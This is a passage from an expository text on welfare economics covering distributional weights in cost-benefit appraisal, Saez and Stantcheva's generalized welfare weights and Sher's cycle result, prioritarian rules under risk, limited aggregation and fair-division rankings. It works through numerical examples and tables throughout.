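The guidance requires officials to show weighted and unweighted figures side by side, so the weights alone do not settle the decision. Officials also must not reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. They should estimate effects on different groups' welfare when a proposal aims to redistribute or has highly significant distributional effects. For smaller effects, a simple description may be enough. These rules limit the damage from a badly chosen exponent, but they also let a minister pick whichever total supports the decision they prefer.

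Weights based on people's starting incomes can bring back Scitovsky's problem if a change is very large. Suppose a scheme raises one household's income from £20,000 to £38,000 and lowers another's from £40,000 to £20,000. At the start, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for the first household, so its gain of £18,000 outweighs the other's loss of £20,000. Afterwards, a pound counts about 2.3 times as much for the second household, so undoing the scheme also passes the cost-benefit test.

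Yet the scheme is clearly bad. It turns incomes of £20,000 and £40,000 into £38,000 and £20,000, so the richer and poorer person swap places and £2,000 is lost. The error comes from multiplying a large change by a weight that is right only for small ones. The solution is to use the curve that the weights come from to score the whole distribution before and after the change. Most public projects change incomes far less than this, so using the weights usually does little harm.

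Finding out who really benefits can be harder. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market into another. For example, if a faster train service raises rents near a station, landlords may get much of the gain that an analyst has credited to their tenants.

### Official guidance in Britain and America

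The 2026 Green Book is the current British guidance, and the UK government has withdrawn earlier editions. In the United States, federal agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse regulations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) records that the White House budget office replaced the 2003 version on November 9, 2023. The new version let agencies weight costs and benefits by how much extra income is worth to the people affected (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which calls for a separate description of distributional effects and has no formula for weighting them.

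Supporters still want agencies to use weights. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many federal agencies could do so. Others defend unweighted sums by saying that regulators should maximise the total and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can target poor people more precisely. This division of labour is reasonable if the tax system does compensate the people who lose. But an unweighted sum can't be used to decide how much the tax system should redistribute. It counts a dollar moved from a millionaire to a destitute person as a one-dollar gain and a one-dollar loss, so any administrative cost makes the transfer look wasteful.

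The problem affects actual rules. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want these rules exempted from the cost-benefit analysis the White House requires, arguing that it often gives no useful guidance on them. A government that exempts them still needs another way to judge them.

### Putting fairness into the weights

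Economists usually judge taxes by choosing a social welfare function and calculating which taxes maximise it. If everyone has the same utility function, extra income matters less to people who have more, and nobody changes how much they earn in response to taxes, a government would maximise the utilitarian sum of utilities by taxing all income at 100 percent and sharing the proceeds equally. Many people would object that this is unfair to those who earned the money, even if it did not discourage any work.

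Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, propose starting from the weights instead. A person's weight is the value society places on giving them one more dollar, and it can depend on anything relevant to fairness, such as how much tax they have paid or what kind of family they come from. To test a small reform:

1. Check that the reform leaves total revenue unchanged once people have adjusted how much they earn.
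2. Multiply each person's tax cut or tax rise by their weight.
3. Approve the reform if the weighted cuts exceed the weighted rises.

Changes in people's earnings matter in the first step but not the second. Someone who has already chosen how much to work gains or loses almost nothing by working slightly more or less, so a small tax change affects their welfare only through the tax itself.

Suppose Family A earns $50,000, pays $15,000 in tax and keeps $35,000. Family B earns $40,000, pays $10,000 and keeps $30,000. A reform would move one dollar from A to B.

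| Type of weight | Example of a rule | A's weight | B's weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 divided by the thousands of dollars a family keeps | 0.029 | 0.033 | Approve |
| Libertarian | Thousands of dollars paid in tax | 15 | 10 | Reject |
| Anti-poverty | 1 below a poverty line of $32,000, 0 above it | 0 | 1 | Approve |

The libertarian weights reflect the idea that people are entitled to what they earn, so their claim to the next dollar strengthens as the government takes more from them. The anti-poverty weights are zero for everyone above the poverty line, even when a reform would help them without harming anyone else. Saez and Stantcheva mention a milder version that gives people above the line a small positive weight.

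Economists can put the new weights into tax formulas they already use. For the highest incomes, the best marginal rate, which is the tax on each extra dollar earned, is

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the average weight of top earners relative to the average for everyone, *a* describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top, and *e* measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. Saez and Stantcheva use 1.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *e*. A utilitarian who thinks an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to the very rich sets *G* at 0, which gives a rate of 57 percent.

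Someone who cares about equality of opportunity might instead give weight only to people from disadvantaged families. In American data, people whose parents had below-median incomes make up half the population and about 17 percent of the top 1 percent of earners. *G* is then about a third, and the top rate falls to 47 percent because some of the people who pay it came from disadvantaged families, a fact that a utilitarian would ignore.

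The method also appears to reconcile fairness with the Pareto principle. If no weight is negative and no small reform passes the test, then no small reform would make everyone better off. This is surprising because Kaplow and Shavell's theorem seemed to show that giving any weight to fairness would sometimes make everyone worse off.

### Who deserves a tax break?

Saez and Stantcheva surveyed about 1,100 American adults in December 2012 to learn what weights people would choose. They used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In most questions, respondents chose which of two families or individuals deserved a $1,000 tax break more.

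| Comparison | First deserves it more | Equally deserving | Second deserves it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $50,000 and pays $15,000, or earns $40,000 and pays $5,000 | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Earns $50,000 and pays $10,000, or earns $40,000 and pays $10,000 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Loves spending, or is frugal and content (same income and tax) | 4% | 74% | 22% |
| Works 60 hours a week at $10 an hour, or 20 hours at $30 | 43% | 54% | 3% |

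In the first comparison, both families keep $35,000, so utilitarian weights that depend only on what a family keeps would treat them equally. In the second, both pay $10,000, so libertarian weights would treat them equally. Most respondents disagreed with each theory, which suggests that they care about both what people keep and what they pay.

The third comparison is the most awkward for a utilitarian, because the person who loves spending would presumably get more from the money, yet hardly anyone thought this was a reason to give it to them. When respondents ranked four people who each received $15,000 a year in benefits, 58 percent put a disabled person first and 37 percent put an unemployed person looking for work first. The other two, who were not looking for work, were each ranked first by under 3 percent.

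Saez and Stantcheva also tried to turn such judgements into a tax rate. They showed each respondent five pairs of imaginary families, drawn from a set of 35 with incomes from $10,000 to $1 million and tax rates from 5 to 50 percent. Families seemed more deserving if they paid more tax and less deserving if they had more income after tax. An extra dollar of tax had only about 0.37 times as large an effect as an extra dollar of after-tax income. If taxes did not affect earnings, this trade-off would justify a marginal rate of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 percent.

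The survey is better evidence that people reject both simple theories than it is for any particular rate. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the implied rate was 85 percent for liberals and 57 percent for conservatives. The implied rate also depends partly on which imaginary families the researchers include. It fell to 61 percent when they left out families with incomes of $500,000 or more.

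### From small steps to a circle

Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method is local. It evaluates small changes to a given tax system and cannot rank two different systems that both pass its test. Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that the local judgements nevertheless imply comparisons between whole tax systems, and that these comparisons form a cycle unless the weights have a utilitarian structure.

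The reasoning resembles working out the height of a hill from its slopes. If we know the slope at every point, we can find the difference in height between two places by adding up the rises and falls along a path between them. The rises and falls cancel out on any walk that returns to its start, so if a list of slopes implies that we could walk uphill all the way round a loop, no hill has those slopes.

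Welfare weights work like slopes, because they indicate whether each small reform makes a tax system better or worse. Sher uses two principles to connect them to a ranking of tax systems. If a reform is desirable according to the weights, a small enough version of it leads to a better system. If every small step on a path between two systems is neutral according to the weights, those systems are equally good.

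Sher's simplest example uses libertarian weights and three equally large regions, East, Interior and West, whose taxes can differ. The version here uses rounder numbers. Everyone has the same abilities and some savings. If extra earnings are untaxed, each person earns 100, and the effort is as bad for them as losing 50. If the government takes all earnings, nobody works. A person is therefore as well off earning 100 and paying a flat charge of 50 as they are facing a 100 percent tax, earning nothing and paying nothing.

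Suppose people in the East start with the flat charge and people in the Interior with the 100 percent tax. The government can gradually swap their positions, adjusting the flat charges so that nobody's welfare changes. At one point, people in the East face a 60 percent rate and pay 32 each, while people in the Interior face an 80 percent rate and pay 18 each. The combined payment of one person from each region is always 50, so revenue stays the same. Nobody gains or loses at any step, so every step is neutral whatever the weights are, and the systems before and after the swap must be equally good.

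Now compare three tax systems that raise the same revenue.

| System | Tax paid in East | Tax paid in Interior | Tax paid in West |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₀ | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| *T*₁ | 52 | 0 | 23 |
| *T*₂ | 1 | 50 | 24 |

- ***T*₀ beats *T*₁.** Moving from *T*₀ to *T*₁ takes 2 more from each person in the East and gives it to the West, although the East has already paid more.
- ***T*₁ beats *T*₂.** Swapping the East and Interior in *T*₁ gives taxes of 2, 50 and 23, which is equally good. Moving from there to *T*₂ takes 1 from each person in the West and gives it to the East, although the West has paid far more.
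- ***T*₂ beats *T*₀.** Swapping the East and Interior in *T*₀ gives taxes of 0, 50 and 25, which is equally good. Moving from there to *T*₂ takes 1 from each person in the East, who has paid nothing, and gives it to the West.

A government that followed the weights could go from *T*₁ to *T*₀, then to *T*₂, and back to *T*₁, without ever making a change for the worse according to the weights.

The cycle arises because the swap changes how much tax people have paid, and therefore their weights, but not how well off they are. Weights that depended only on welfare would stay the same. People in the West are better off than people in the East by 25 in *T*₀, 27 in *T*₂ and 29 in *T*₁, so a rule that favours the worse off ranks the three systems in that order.

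### Which kinds of fairness survive?

Sher proves that weights avoid cycles exactly when they have what he calls a utilitarian structure, meaning that each person's weight depends only on how well off that person is, counting both consumption and effort. The result does not require different taxes for different regions, and the cycles can involve tax systems that are as similar as we like. The 2021 version of the proof assumes that a flat charge does not affect how much people work, and Sher conjectures that a similar result holds without this assumption.

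The condition allows more fairness than its name suggests, because weights may differ between people for reasons that taxes cannot change. A government can consistently give more weight to everyone who grew up in a poor family. But it cannot let a person's weight rise with the tax they have paid, because two tax systems can leave someone equally well off while taking different amounts from them. Anti-poverty weights that depend only on consumption have the same problem. A person's weight would fall when they consume more, even if they work so much harder that they are no better off.

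Even libertarian weights are consistent if incomes are fixed. Anyone who pays more tax then has less left, so the tax they have paid determines how well off they are. For the same reason, the Green Book's weights are consistent when a project does not affect how much people work.

The theorem also explains how Saez and Stantcheva seemed to escape the conflict between fairness and the Pareto principle. Sher argues that we cannot in general have moral considerations that go beyond people's preferences, a principle like Pareto's, and a consistent ranking of outcomes all at once. The generalized weights keep the first two by giving up the consistent ranking.

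### Does the cycle matter?

A defender of the weights can point out that Saez and Stantcheva never claimed to offer a full ranking of tax systems. They ask whether any small reform would improve a given system, and they say that in most applications there is only one system that no small reform would improve. Sher answers that if the current system fails this test, a government has to examine others. A general rule that assigns weights based on income, tax and other characteristics already applies to those other systems, so it is fair to ask whether the judgements it implies about them are consistent.

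The defender can also point out that all three systems in the cycle are wasteful, because a whole region faces a 100 percent tax and does no work. The government could replace that tax with a flat charge slightly below 50, which would raise more money and leave the people who pay it better off. If it shared the extra revenue, everyone would gain, so the test would favour abandoning all three systems.

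This makes the example less worrying for someone who uses the weights only to find the best tax system. It does not help someone who uses them to judge reforms to an imperfect system, which is where governments nearly always start. Saez and Stantcheva count the ability to judge such reforms among the method's advantages.

The theorem also affects how to interpret the survey. Suppose a respondent has a consistent ranking of tax systems but thinks that people who have paid more tax deserve more help. Any libertarian weights we infer from their answers will contradict at least part of their ranking, because the weights imply a cycle, which a consistent ranking cannot contain. Sher grants that many people may not have consistent views about taxes, but a method for representing people's values should also work for those who do.

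### Scoring fairness directly

Sher thinks the mistake is to treat fairness as a matter of whose dollars count for more. A libertarian who believes that people are entitled to their earnings objects to the taking itself, however well off it leaves them. Sher's 2021 paper therefore sketches a score that counts the taking separately:

score = *α* × (total welfare) − (1 − *α*) × (total wrong done by taxing people)

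The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much welfare matters compared with entitlements. A second formula measures how wrong it is to take a given amount from someone. Because every tax system gets a single score, the ranking cannot contain cycles.

No set of welfare weights can reproduce this score. If a reform leads someone to earn more and so pay more tax, the extra payment doesn't count under the weights, because the person chose it and is no worse off, but it counts in the score as a greater violation of what they are entitled to.

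But a system can score higher even when it is worse for everyone. Suppose Ann pays 40 in tax and Bob pays 10, and a reform would make both pay 25. Ann's tax falls by 15, but her marginal rate rises, so she gives up worthwhile work and loses 16 by doing so. Bob's tax rises by 15, but his marginal rate falls, so he works more and gains 14 from the extra work. Each ends up worse off by 1. If the wrong done to a person is the square of their tax divided by 100, the total wrong falls from 17 to 12.5. With *α* at 0.5, the reform raises the score by 1.25.

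Sher accepts that taking rights seriously leads to such results, and says that economists who insist on the Pareto principle are making a moral claim they must defend. That is reasonable, but the example is hard to defend even on libertarian grounds. The score is supposed to protect what Ann and Bob are entitled to, and people can usually waive their own entitlements. Both would gladly do so here to keep the old system, but their consent doesn't affect the score.

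Fairness can also be built into the measure of welfare. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, whose work Sher discusses, use principles of fairness to choose the utility function that represents each person's well-being, then rank tax systems with an ordinary social welfare function. Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, which makes extra consumption worth the same to everyone at the poverty line, follows a similar strategy. This approach avoids cycles and respects the Pareto principle, but Sher doubts that it can capture every value. If each person is equally well off under two tax systems, it has to rank the systems as equally good, even if one takes far more from some people than the other does.

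## What does a fairness rule cost when outcomes are uncertain?

Tax reforms, medical treatments and public projects rarely have certain results, so a planner needs to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish ex ante rules, which rank risky choices by people's prospects beforehand, from ex post rules, which evaluate how each possible result would turn out for people and then take account of its likelihood. The utilitarian sum gives the same ranking either way if everyone agrees on the probabilities, because the sum of people's expected welfare equals the expected total. Rules that favour the worse off usually lack this property.

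### Overruling everybody

Suppose Ann and Bob face two options. Option S gives each of them a welfare of 36. Under option R, a fair coin toss decides which of them gets 100 and which gets 0. Each has an expected welfare of 50 under R, so both prefer it. A prioritarian planner who adds up the square roots of people's welfare scores S at 6 + 6 = 12 and R at 10 + 0 = 10, however the coin lands. The planner therefore chooses S, even though Ann and Bob both prefer R.

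Choosing S violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Harsanyi's theorem relies on that principle. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that we should not apply it here. Ann and Bob agree on R only because neither knows who will lose. The planner doesn't know either, but knows that one will end up with 100 and the other with 0, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which. If both knew how the coin would land, the loser would prefer S. By choosing S, the planner gives the worse-off person's informed preference priority over a preference that both hold without knowing the outcome.

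*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined. R gives Ann an expected 50 but gives "the person who will lose the toss" a certain 0. Whether R improves everyone's prospects may therefore depend on how we refer to them.

These are good reasons not to treat the agreement as decisive. But Ann and Bob know that one of them will lose, and they accept the risk anyway. Nobody has misled them, and the loser would find it hard to complain that the planner should have protected them from a gamble they wanted.

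Similar conflicts arise over health insurance. Fleurbaey considers people who get less out of consumption when they are ill. Suppose half the population will fall ill, a healthy person's welfare is the square root of their consumption, and an ill person's is half the square root of theirs. If average consumption is 50, people who don't yet know their fate would choose to consume 80 if healthy and 20 if ill. That maximises their expected welfare, but it gives the healthy a welfare of about 8.9 and the ill about 2.2. A planner who puts the worst-off first would give 20 to the healthy and 80 to the ill, so that everyone's welfare is about 4.5.

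The conflict depends on how risk affects what is good for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, priority for the worse off never violates the ex ante Pareto principle if the value of a gamble to each person is calculated with the same curve that transforms people's welfare. If that curve is the square root, S is worth 6 to Ann and R only 5, so she prefers S herself. But this solution requires people to be exactly as averse to risk in their own welfare as the planner is to inequality.

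Applying priority to results has another drawback that concern about inequality cannot justify. In option T, one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 100 each or 0 each. They are certain to end up equal, and each has an expected value of 50, yet T also scores 10 and loses to S. The same rule would reject the gamble even for someone alone in the world who wanted to take it.

### A fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 with a case about one indivisible good. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to it, and whoever gets it has a welfare of 100 while the other has 0. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann, because Bob then has a chance. But total welfare is 100 either way, so the expected sum ranks the two options as equally good. Adding the square roots of their welfare levels also ranks the options equally, because that sum is 10 whoever gets the good.

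As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Diamond rejects one of the consistency conditions that Harsanyi imposes on society's ranking of gambles. Under this condition, which is called independence but differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change how they compare. Suppose giving the good to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. If we mix each option with an even chance of giving it to Ann, the first mixture gives it to Ann for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss between Ann and Bob. The condition implies that the two mixtures are equally good, but Diamond thinks the toss is better.

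A planner can agree with Diamond by giving priority to people with worse prospects. The toss gives Ann and Bob an expected 50 each, and the square roots add up to about 14.1, compared with 10 for giving the good to Ann. Diamond, and later Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, defended this ex ante approach.

Critics reply that such a planner would never hand over the good. If Ann wins the toss, the planner can give her the good, which scores 10, or toss again, which scores 14.1. Tossing again scores higher in the same way after every result.

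Epstein and Segal answer that the planner can take the past into account and calculate people's prospects at one relevant time. Bob has already had his chance, so fairness does not require another toss. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend a similar view. They suggest that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good, and argue that a planner who values chances this way need not abandon earlier plans. Such a planner rejects the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Rejecting it seems right in this case, because a second toss would cheat Ann, and we cannot explain why without mentioning the first.

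John Broome suggests including the fairness of the procedure in people's welfare. If being denied a fair chance lowers Bob's welfare by 1, giving the good to Ann produces a total of 99 and the toss produces 100. The sum then favours the toss, and we can keep Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey, in *Whither Social Choice?*, thinks it is possible in principle to include people's chances in a measure of how well off they end up, but lists this among the open questions. The number is hard to justify. Bob might never find out that he was denied a chance, and if we subtract 1 only to make the toss win, we are still using a side-rule but calling it part of his welfare.

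### Priority for prospects

In Ann and Bob's original choice, a planner who uses priority for prospects scores R at 14.1 and S at 12, which matches their own preference. But however the coin lands, the same planner will score the final distribution at 10 under R and 12 under S. The planner therefore approves R while knowing that it will lead to a worse result.

Fleurbaey gives a larger example, in which climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm those in the tropics, or do the reverse. Both distributions are much worse than the present one, but nobody's expected welfare falls, because everyone might gain. Priority for prospects then implies that the change does no harm, even though the planner will judge the result a catastrophe either way.

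This violates state dominance, the principle that an option is better if its result is better in every state of the world. No prioritarian rule can satisfy both state dominance and the ex ante Pareto principle. Under the square-root rule, for example, the two principles conflict because S has the better result whichever way the coin lands, but R gives everyone better prospects.

*Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) shows that priority for prospects doesn't even guarantee that people get the prospects they want. Suppose we toss the coin first and then decide whether to give both people 36 or to give the winner 100 and the loser 0. No risk remains when we decide, so the equal split wins by 12 to 10 after either result. Before the toss, each person can therefore expect only 36, whereas each could have expected 50 if we always gave the winner 100.

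A planner could avoid this by choosing the best plan at the start and sticking to it, much as Epstein and Segal's planner refuses a second toss. Gustafsson objects that the choice of starting point is arbitrary. If planners start from the first choice they face, one who first decides after heads and another who first decides after tails will still both choose the equal split. If all planners start from the beginning of time, many people have no definite prospects at that point, because they might never exist. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to cover all public policy, but it matters less for Diamond's lottery, which has an obvious beginning.

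### Ranking results by an equal equivalent

Other critics of Harsanyi, including Matthew Adler, Alex Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, reject the ex ante Pareto principle instead. Fleurbaey wants to overrule people only when a gamble creates inequality. He replaces each possible result with the welfare level that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages those levels, weighted by probability.

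If we add up the square roots of what each person gets, (100, 0) is as good as (25, 25), because both score 10. In R, one person gets 100 and the other gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so R is worth 25. S is worth 36. In T, both people get 100 or both get 0, so its average value is 50. Fleurbaey's rule therefore ranks S above R even when Ann and Bob want R, but it ranks T above S, so they can have T if they want it.

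| Rule | S: 36 each | R: one gets 100, the other 0 | T: both get 100 or both get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Square roots of results | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Square roots of prospects | 12 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Fleurbaey's equal equivalent | 36 | 25 | 50 |

Fleurbaey proves that only rules of this general form satisfy state dominance, the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain, and the ex ante Pareto principle when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. The proof allows any degree of inequality aversion, and if there is none, the rule becomes the utilitarian sum.

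If 0 represents an early death, the rule prefers a 50% chance that everyone dies to the certainty that half of them will, which may seem backwards. Fleurbaey replies that total disasters seem worse mainly because they could prevent later generations from existing, and that we should count those generations separately. He also finds it intuitive that a hazard that is certain to kill somebody is less acceptable than one that may kill nobody.

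### Why the dead might matter

Under Fleurbaey's rule, the ranking of one person's options can depend on the welfare of people they do not affect. Suppose Ann can have either a certain welfare of 36 or an even chance of 100 or 0, and her choice does not affect Bob. If Bob's welfare is 25, the gamble scores 31.25 and the safe option 30.25. If his welfare is 64, the gamble scores 48.5 and the safe option 49. The planner therefore approves Ann's gamble only if Bob is badly enough off.

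Bob could be someone who died centuries ago. Fleurbaey replies that it makes sense to worry about a risk that could leave people worse off than their ancestors. In versions of his rule that weight people by their rank, the living may take any shared risk that is certain to leave them better off than their ancestors. But in the square-root version, the welfare of the dead can reverse a ranking even in those cases.

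A planner could leave out the dead, but then the ranking of two plans might change just because someone had died. Fleurbaey thinks this would rarely cause trouble in practice, since most decisions also affect people alive now. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that, within Fleurbaey's approach, the dead are irrelevant only if the rule is utilitarian or takes a special multiplicative form. This form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's welfare stays within certain limits.

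Fleurbaey shows that inequality aversion conflicts even with letting people take risks that affect nobody else. Here are three options that depend on a fair coin toss, with Ann's welfare listed first.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gambles | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Ann gambles | 40.1, 20 | 0.1, 20 |
| Both share a gamble | 29.9, 29.9 | 9.9, 9.9 |

1. Ann's gamble is better than no gamble, because she expects 20.1 and Bob is unaffected.
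2. No gamble is better than the shared gamble, because each person expects only 19.9 from sharing.
3. Ann's gamble must therefore be better than the shared gamble.
4. But the shared gamble leads to an equal distribution with a total only 0.3 lower, whichever way the coin lands. Adding up square roots ranks its result higher in both cases, so state dominance requires the opposite ranking.

For a planner with weaker inequality aversion, we can move the numbers closer to 20, 30 and 10 until the same conflict appears. Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts both state dominance and the permission must rank options by a weighted sum of expected welfare. This is a stronger argument for the sum than Harsanyi's original because it assumes much less. The planner has to respect people's prospects only when everyone who takes a risk shares it equally and everyone else is unaffected. Fleurbaey replies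 that ranking Ann's gamble lower does not mean the government should forbid it, since stopping people from doing what they want might make them worse off still. But an adviser who accepts this still has to call her gamble a change for the worse, although it improves her prospects and leaves Bob no worse off.

The sum has its own difficulties when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose a safe option gives Ann and Bob 60 each, and a bet on an election gives the winner 100 and the loser 0. If each is 90 percent sure of winning, both expect 90 and prefer the bet. But the total will be 100 with the bet and 120 without it, whoever wins the election. Here even a utilitarian must choose between following everyone's wishes and getting the larger total. Mongin and Pivato point out that the ex ante and ex post approaches are compatible when probabilities are given, but not when people have to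 form their own.

### When we do not know who needs help

Limited aggregation, which ignores claims too weak to count against a much stronger one, also needs a way to handle risk. Its supporters would rescue a trapped miner rather than cure any number of sore throats.

An ex ante version reduces each person's claim in proportion to their chance of benefiting. If one of 10,000 miners is trapped and we don't know which, each has a ten-thousandth of the claim that a known victim would have. The claims of people with sore throats may then become relevant and outweigh the miners' claims. An ex post version is meant to avoid this by using the claims people would have in each possible situation, since whoever is trapped has a strong claim to rescue.

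Steuwer (2021) argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose a life is worth 10,000 units and curing a sore throat is worth 1. We could test which claims are relevant within each possible situation separately. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the miner is already dead, nothing competes with the sore throats in that situation, so they count. Weighted by probability, the miner's claim is 9,900 and each sore throat's is 0.01. With more than 990,000 sore throats, we would abandon a miner who is 99 percent likely to be alive. Since no rescue is certain to succeed, the limit on aggregation would hardly ever protect anyone.

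The alternative is to compare claims across all possible situations. If we do this before adjusting for probability, even a tiny chance that the miner is alive makes lesser claims irrelevant. We would have to attempt an almost hopeless rescue, no matter how many people we could relieve of chronic pain instead.

Adjusting for probability first causes trouble when we cannot identify the victim. Suppose 10,000 people were on a sinking ship, and there is an even chance that exactly one is still alive, but we don't know who. Each passenger has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the survivor, so each has a claim of 0.5. People with sore throats have an unopposed claim only if nobody is alive, so each of their claims is also reduced to 0.5. Their claims are then relevant, and enough of them outweigh the rescue. But if we knew who the possible survivor was, that person's claim would be 5,000 and we would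 ignore the sore throats.

A supporter could treat situations as the same if they differ only in who survives. Steuwer answers that this works only if every passenger faces the same harm. If one would lose a limb, another would be paralysed and others would suffer other harms, up to death, the situations differ in ways that matter morally, so we have to reduce each claim separately. We might then launch a rescue if every passenger risked losing a limb, but not if some risked something worse.

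If we instead considered only the strongest claim that anyone turns out to have, a risk of killing a thousand people together would count for no more than an equally likely risk of killing one.

These failures show that the ex post version needs a better formula. Steuwer concludes that they also strengthen the case for the ex ante version, but that version gives up protection where a health service most often needs it. A screening programme may be certain to save lives even though no one knows beforehand whose. If each person's chance of being saved is small enough, the ex ante version lets a large number of sore throats outweigh those lives.

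## Do theories that avoid welfare numbers escape the problem?

Most of the side-rules discussed so far repair methods that start from welfare numbers, so a critic might look for a method that doesn't use them. Economists who study fair division look at what people have and what they would accept in its place. Rawls compares people's rights, opportunities and incomes. A series of posts on the LessWrong forum proposes asking what one person would choose if they had to live everyone's life.

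### Dividing apples and bread

Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide 12 apples and 12 loaves of bread. To Ann, one apple is always worth three loaves, and to Bob, one loaf is always worth three apples. We don't know which of them enjoys food more.

A division satisfies no-envy if nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own. One way to achieve this is to give people equal incomes and let them shop at the same prices. Ann then has no reason to envy Bob's bundle, because she could have bought it herself.

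The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed egalitarian equivalence in 1978. It uses a reference bundle, such as one apple and one loaf. For each person, we find how many copies of the bundle they would like exactly as much as what they have. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if this number is the same for everyone. Three apples are worth nine loaves to Ann, so she likes her 12 apples as much as nine apples and nine loaves, which is nine copies of the bundle.

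The table compares an equal split with two trades that could follow it, in which Ann gives Bob her six loaves for either four or six of his apples.

| Division | Ann has | Bob has | Copies for Ann | Copies for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 6 loaves | 6 | 6 |
| Four-apple trade | 10 apples | 2 apples, 12 loaves | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Six-apple trade | 12 apples | 12 loaves | 9 | 9 |

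Ann and Bob both prefer either trade to the equal split, but the no-envy test cannot distinguish these divisions because none of them causes envy. Counting copies does distinguish them, without information about how much pleasure anyone gets. If Ann enjoyed food ten times as much, she would still find 12 apples exactly as good as nine of each.

### Ranking every division

A government usually has to choose between imperfect options, so it needs a ranking of all of them, not just a description of the ideal. No-envy is a poor basis for such a ranking. As Fleurbaey and Trannoy report in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (2003), Koichi Tadenuma proved that using no-envy to rank outcomes whenever the Pareto principle doesn't rank them leads to cycles.

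Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet build rankings from egalitarian equivalence in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. They score each division by the lowest number of copies for anyone. The equal split scores 6, the four-apple trade 7.5 and the six-apple trade 9. If everyone prefers their bundle in one division to the one they get in another, everyone's number is higher in the first, so the ranking satisfies the Pareto principle.

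Arrow's theorem rules out this ranking only because of the independence condition, which requires society to rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. Suppose Bob's tastes change to match Ann's, so an apple is worth three loaves to him too. His bundle is then worth 3 copies after the six-apple trade and 4.5 after the four-apple trade. These are now the lowest numbers for each trade, so the ranking reverses and the four-apple trade comes first. Yet Ann still prefers the six-apple trade and Bob still prefers the four-apple one, so the independence condition forbids the reversal. That seems unreasonable, because leaving Bob without apples is much worse for him once he mainly wants apples.

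Fleurbaey and Maniquet replace Arrow's condition with milder ones. One lets the ranking of two divisions depend on which other bundles each person finds exactly as good as the ones they would get in those two, but on nothing else about their preferences. In *Social Choice and Just Institutions* (2007), Fleurbaey argues that Arrow reached an impossibility only by making unreasonable demands, and that we can rank institutions without comparing people's well-being. He has pointed out that markets and cost-benefit analysis violate Arrow's condition too.

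Fleurbaey and Maniquet add a moral argument, drawing on Rawls and Dworkin, that people are responsible for their aims and for how satisfied they are with what they have. Someone who gets less satisfaction from a fair share therefore has no claim to a larger one. We can cut a cake into equal slices without knowing who enjoys cake most. Under this approach, Nozick's utility monster gets nothing extra, but neither does someone whose depression takes the pleasure out of everything they own. The depression affects the ranking only if it changes which goods they would swap for which, or if we count mental health as one of the goods.

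### When helping the person with less goes in a circle

Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that even a seemingly safe principle for comparing people by their goods can contradict the Pareto principle as soon as two people have different tastes. The principle is a version of Pigou-Dalton that approves a transfer from someone who has more of every good to someone who has less of every good, and it does not require a reference bundle.

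Here is an example with Ann's and Bob's original tastes. The last two columns again count copies of one apple and one loaf, and each person prefers bundles with higher numbers.

| Division | Ann has | Bob has | Copies for Ann | Copies for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 9 apples, 1 loaf | 12 apples, 8 loaves | 7 | 9 |
| *X* | 10 apples, 4 loaves | 11 apples, 5 loaves | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| *Y* | 8 apples, 12 loaves | 1 apple, 9 loaves | 9 | 7 |
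| *Z* | 5 apples, 11 loaves | 4 apples, 10 loaves | 6.5 | 8.5 |

1. In *W*, Bob has more of both goods. He gives Ann one apple and three loaves, which leads to *X*. He still has more of both, so the transfer is an improvement.
2. Ann and Bob both prefer *Y* to *X*, so moving to *Y* is an improvement.
3. In *Y*, Ann has more of both goods. She gives Bob three apples and one loaf, which leads to *Z*. She still has more of both, so this is also an improvement.
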